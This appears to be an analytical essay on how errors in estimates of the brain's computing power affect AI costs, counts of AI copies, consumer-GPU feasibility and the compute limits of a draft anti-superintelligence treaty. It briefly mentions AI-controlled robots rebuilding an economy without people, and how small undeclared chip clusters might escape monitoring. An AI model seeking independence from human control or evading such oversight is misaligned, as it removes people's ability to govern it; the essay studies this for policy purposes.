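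*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* is a forum post about how much computing power is safe. Its author considers a single Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, almost certainly safe, and thinks the ten fastest supercomputers could almost certainly run a very powerful AI. A factor of 100 would probably not change either judgment, but the line between safe and unsafe amounts of computing power is hard to find.

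### The threshold test with probabilities

An estimate rarely has sharp limits, so it is more realistic to ask how likely a given speed is to be enough. Suppose the true requirement follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with median M and a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude. Then

chance that A is enough = Φ((log10 A − log10 M) ÷ s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its center. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the chances are:

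| Median requirement | Chance that 10^14 FLOP/s is enough | Chance that 10^20 FLOP/s is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 84% | Over 99.99% |
| 10^15 | 16% | Over 99.99% |
| 10^17 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

For someone with 10^14 FLOP/s, raising the median estimate from 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s lowers the chance of success by 68 percentage points, from likely to unlikely. Raising it by another factor of 100, to 10^17, lowers the chance by only 16 more points. For someone with 10^20 FLOP/s, neither change makes a practical difference.

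A correction to the median matters less when the bell curve is wider. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, raising the median from 10^13 to 10^15 lowers the chance that 10^14 is enough from 69% to 31%.

The larger the possible loss, the smaller the chance worth acting on. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $2 million if 10^14 turns out to be enough. It is worth buying only if the chance that 10^14 is enough is above 50%, so raising the median from 10^13 to 10^15 changes the decision. If the loss would be $100 million, the precaution is worth buying at any chance above 1%. Raising the median from 10^13 to 10^15 then doesn't change the decision, but raising it from 10^15 to 10^17 does, because the chance falls below 1%.

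### The price of a human equivalent

A hundredfold error in an estimate of the brain's computing power causes a hundredfold error in the estimated cost of running a computer to match it. Grace calculated in 2015 that one operation per second, sustained for an hour, cost about 10^−13 dollars. At that price, a computer matching Moravec's estimate of the brain, 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, cost about $3 an hour to run. If his estimate was 100 times too high, the cost was 3 cents an hour, and if it was 100 times too low, the cost was $300. Grace compared these machines with a person who costs $100 an hour, so the error could change which was cheaper.

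Computing has become much cheaper since then. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. Over three years of constant use, that comes to about $1.20 an hour for 10^15 FLOP/s. If chips improve at the rate Epoch AI has found, the same computing power would cost about 80 cents an hour in 2026.

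| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Cost per hour in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | 4 cents |
| Kurzweil (2005) | 10^16 | $1,000 | $12 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10^18 | $100,000 | $1,200 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10^22 | $1 billion | $12 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10^25 | $1 trillion | $12 billion |

The 2025 prices leave out electricity and the rest of the computer, and they are based on chips that always run at full speed. They are also for operations on 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the numbers people usually used to rate computers in 2015.

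By 2025, an error in Moravec's figure no longer affected whether a machine was cheaper than a worker paid $100 an hour. Even if the brain needs 100 times more computing power than he thought, the machine costs less than $4 an hour. An error in Kurzweil's figure had come to affect the comparison, because the machine costs $12 an hour if he was right and $1,200 if his estimate was 100 times too low.

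An employer who already knows that machines are cheaper still has to budget for them. Running a million systems for a year would cost about $105 billion if Kurzweil's figure is right, $1 billion if it is 100 times too high and $10.5 trillion if it is 100 times too low.

People also disagree about how cheap machines with human abilities must be to make economic sense. Moravec thought the price was about $1,000. Grace thought someone would build one by the time it cost about $1 million, because a computer that lasts three years and replaces $50-an-hour work is worth about that much. By Grace's arithmetic, a $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week costs 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times that. The two prices differ by a factor of 1,000, so knowing the brain's computing power to within a factor of 100 would not settle when people would start buying such machines.

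A hundredfold error in the price also changes whether the lack of a robot revolution is evidence about the importance of software. Grace reasoned that if Moravec was right, and if hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should have started by 2015. It hadn't, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong. But if the true cost was $300 an hour, hardware could still have been the main obstacle.

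### How many human equivalents the chips could run

The number of AI systems that a stock of chips can run is also in direct proportion to the estimate, but inversely. The forum post *Counting AGIs* puts this as a division:

number of systems = available computing power ÷ computing power per system

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, calculated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the hardware used to train it. He assumed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, which takes hardware that performs 3 × 10^18 operations per second. He estimated that GPT-4 needs 10^12 operations to produce each token, and he counted 10 tokens per second as the output of one person. On these assumptions, the hardware could run 300,000 copies at that speed.

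Each of Davidson's copies uses 10^13 operations per second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. If a system with human abilities needed Carlsmith's higher figures, the same hardware could run far fewer copies. The table compares that hardware with OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts those chips at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or about 1.7 × 10^21 operations per second at full speed.

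| Operations per second for each system | Systems on GPT-4's training hardware | Systems on OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 300,000 | 170 million |
| 10^15 | 3,000 | 1.7 million |
| 10^17 | 30 | 17,000 |

The United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. Adding 170 million systems that could each do a typical worker's job would more than double that workforce, while adding 1.7 million would increase it by about 1%.

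Another threshold is the number of people who work on improving AI, which *Counting AGIs* puts between several thousand and several tens of thousands. If at least as many AI systems could do this work, they would probably speed it up considerably. GPT-4's training hardware could run 30 such systems or 3,000, depending on a factor of 100 in the brain estimate. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could run 17,000 even at the highest estimate of the computing power each would need. Growth in hardware had therefore largely settled whether AI systems could match the number of people improving AI, but their effect on the whole workforce still depended on the brain estimate.

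Other published counts vary just as widely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected companies to be able to run perhaps 100 million human equivalents soon after developing human-level AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected millions of copies that work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In another calculation, Davidson got about 3 trillion systems by assuming that each needs 10^16 operations per second and that 10^36 operations are available over a year. Much of this variation comes from assumptions about how many chips will exist, so the counts could differ greatly even if everyone agreed about the brain's computing power.

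If a company underestimates the computing power an AI needs by a factor of 100, it can make up for only part of the error by using more of its chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. If each copy needed 100 times more computing power, the same share would support only 10,000. Even with all its chips, the company could run only about 170,000.

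Researchers can count digital workers without estimating the brain's computing power. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) compares the tokens that OpenAI's models process each day with the number a person processes by reading, thinking and writing, and gets 7 million workers. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, uses developers' prices for their models to estimate that half an hour on an H100 is worth an hour of expert work. At the end of 2024, the world had the equivalent of about 4 million H100s, enough for 8 million workers at a time. There are about a billion human knowledge workers.

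Both calculations cover only tasks that AI models can already do, so the workers they count can do a narrower range of tasks than a brain equivalent could. They also depend on conversions that may be far off. If Milkweed's figure of half an hour were 100 times too high, the chips of 2024 could have done the work of 800 million people, nearly as many as all knowledge workers. If it were 100 times too low, they could have done the work of only 80,000.

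### A gaming computer or a data center

For some questions, the size of the machine matters more than its price. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might be built like a brain, gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer could run, at human speed, an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed that the computer had an RTX 4090, a graphics card that performs 8.3 × 10^13 operations per second, and that developers had already spent several years making the program efficient.

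Byrnes started from Carlsmith's count of the spikes that reach synapses, but lowered the top of the range from 10^15 to 10^14 per second. He allowed one operation per spike instead of up to 100, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second for the brain. He also argued that a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write the method directly, without simulating neurons. He compared this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop, which is much faster than using the laptop to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. He guessed that writing the method directly would reduce the number of operations by another factor of about 100, but gave no calculation.

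Without that last factor, the top of his range is slightly more than the card can deliver, but with it the card can deliver at least 80 times his estimate.

Readers of the post gave reasons to expect a much higher requirement. One pointed out that graphics cards reach their top speed only when they multiply dense grids of numbers, while most pairs of neurons aren't connected. By this reader's estimate, filling in the missing connections with zeros would raise the requirement to about 10^17 operations per second, more than 1,000 times what the card can do. The reader also argued that the card's memory was too slow. If each operation requires about one byte from memory, 10^14 operations per second require 10^14 bytes per second. The card can read only 10^12 bytes per second, so the job would take 100 cards.

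Another reader, a computer engineer, calculated that storing the strength of every connection in the brain would take 68 terabytes. That would require about 960 A100 data center chips. The chips alone would cost $24 million, and the total would be perhaps $50 million.

Byrnes told the first reader that the brain doesn't seem to get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does, so he doubted that it has so many synapses in order to save computation. He told the engineer that a program doesn't have to copy the brain's neurons one by one, since a single unit of code might do the work of a group of 100. In the post, he had estimated that an adult's brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of information. He later raised this to as much as 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man who had reportedly memorized thousands of books, but he kept his original probabilities. The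 RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for the lower estimate but not for the higher one. A machine that is fast enough could therefore still have too little memory.

For an employer, a factor of 100 might not matter much. Byrnes noted that in 2023 anyone could rent eight A100 chips for less than $10 an hour, and he thought this would be enough even if he had underestimated the requirement by a factor of ten. If he had underestimated it by a factor of 100, ten times as many chips would cost less than $100 an hour, which is still very little to pay for work as good as John von Neumann's.

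The difference is much larger for a government that wants to control who can run such a system. People had bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly for gaming. If one card is enough, the hardware is already in private homes. A group of 100 cards is easier to notice, and far fewer people could afford it. The computing power required also affects whether AI systems could survive without people. Byrnes thought that a few robots under an AI's control might rebuild an industrial economy from salvaged parts, but that this would be very unlikely if each robot needed a data center with 10,000 advanced chips.

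In 2025, Byrnes extended his claim to training. He expects someone to discover a new kind of AI, unlike language models, that learns from scratch on about one gaming card. He suggested this would take a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so training the new system would take about 2 × 10^22. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence, and he thinks monitoring large data centers would help only a little. Nobody has found such a method, and his numbers rely on his view of what the brain computes.

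### Legal limits on hardware

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence. The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It also requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

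The limits on training and on chips support each other. By the draft's figures, someone with 16 undeclared H100s running at half their top 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the ban at 10^24.

Scher and colleagues chose these limits by looking at what existing models could do, not from a brain estimate. An error in the brain estimate therefore doesn't make the limits wrong for current methods. But it does change how much protection they would give if someone found a method as efficient as the brain's. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, and a person's first 32 years last about 10^9 seconds:

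| Brain's speed, operations per second | Brains that 16 H100s could match | Operations in 32 years | Treatment of a training run of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1,600 | 10^22 | At the monitoring threshold |
| 10^15 | 16 | 10^24 | At the limit of what is legal |
| 10^17 | 0.16 | 10^26 | 100 times over the limit |

Carlsmith's range therefore spans both the limit on chips and the limits on training. An unmonitored group of chips could run more than a thousand brain equivalents at the low end of the range, but not even one at full speed at the high end. The training that Byrnes expects, at 2 × 10^22 operations, would be legal but need approval. If his estimate is 100 times too high, the training would fall below the monitoring threshold and take 16 H100s a few hours. If his estimate is 100 times too low, the training would be illegal and take the same chips about four years.

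Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty might fail if someone found a kind of AI that needs far less computing. This is one reason the draft also restricts research.

The requirement also determines whether inspectors could find violators. According to the draft, data centers with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find those with 1,000, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A treaty that relies on finding dangerous projects is much more likely to work if such a project needs 10,000 chips instead of 100.

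Errors of a factor of 100 in opposite directions can do very unequal harm. If officials set a limit 100 times too low, they block useful AI systems and have to inspect many harmless computers, but if they set it 100 times too high, someone may build the system that the treaty was supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues therefore prefer to set the limits low, and say the limit on chips might have to fall to eight H100s.

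Better algorithms would also make any fixed limit less safe over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, officials would have to lower the limit on chips just as quickly, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years. In less than five years, the limit would fall to a single RTX 4090. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

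Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limits on computation to compensate for better algorithms. The draft treaty allows similar changes, and in an emergency the head of its technical body could change the limits immediately for 30 days. Lowering the limits would help if officials noticed the progress in time, but it can't undo the training of an existing system.

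### When growth makes the error unimportant

Defenders of the insensitivity claim can reply that hardware and software improve so fast that machines will soon pass the threshold whichever brain estimate is right. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year and better algorithms cut the computing needed threefold a year, the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of 100 in about three years. The number of chips is growing quickly too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom doubled the computing power of its chip shipments in the third quarter of 2026, and that quarter's chips had more computing power than OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025.

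This reply is good enough when the choice would be the same whether machines pass the threshold now or a few years later. Byrnes, for example, thinks superintelligence is probably 5 to 25 years away, but says the timing within that range makes little difference to his plans, because researchers should start work on safety now either way. A company choosing where to build a data center that will operate for 20 years might also be able to ignore a three-year delay.

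The reply is weaker for anyone who has to act within those three years. An employer who signs a one-year contract for chips pays this year's price, and a government deciding whether to inspect gaming computers can't base that decision on the hardware requirements of 2030. The figure of three years also assumes that better training methods reduce the computing power needed to run models. Aschenbrenner says they often do, but not always. Developers may also use the efficiency gains to build larger models. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times as many parameters as GPT-4 and ten times as much training data. OpenAI would then need 100 times as much computing power to train it, but could run only ten times as many copies on the training hardware.

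Growth can also stop. *Counting AGIs* describes an "AI coldsnap", several years in which AI stays at about human level. This could happen if a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips, governments halted development, or the methods stopped improving. If no new chips arrived and the programs stayed the same, the number of human-level systems would depend on the chips that already existed. A country that expected 100 million digital workers and got 1 million would have only 1 million until growth resumed.

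MIRI's draft treaty is meant to stop much of this growth. It restricts research into better algorithms and lets the coalition limit how many AI chips factories produce each year. If it worked, a threshold that machines had not yet reached could stay out of reach for decades. But a limit that officials had set 100 times too high would stay too high until someone noticed the error.
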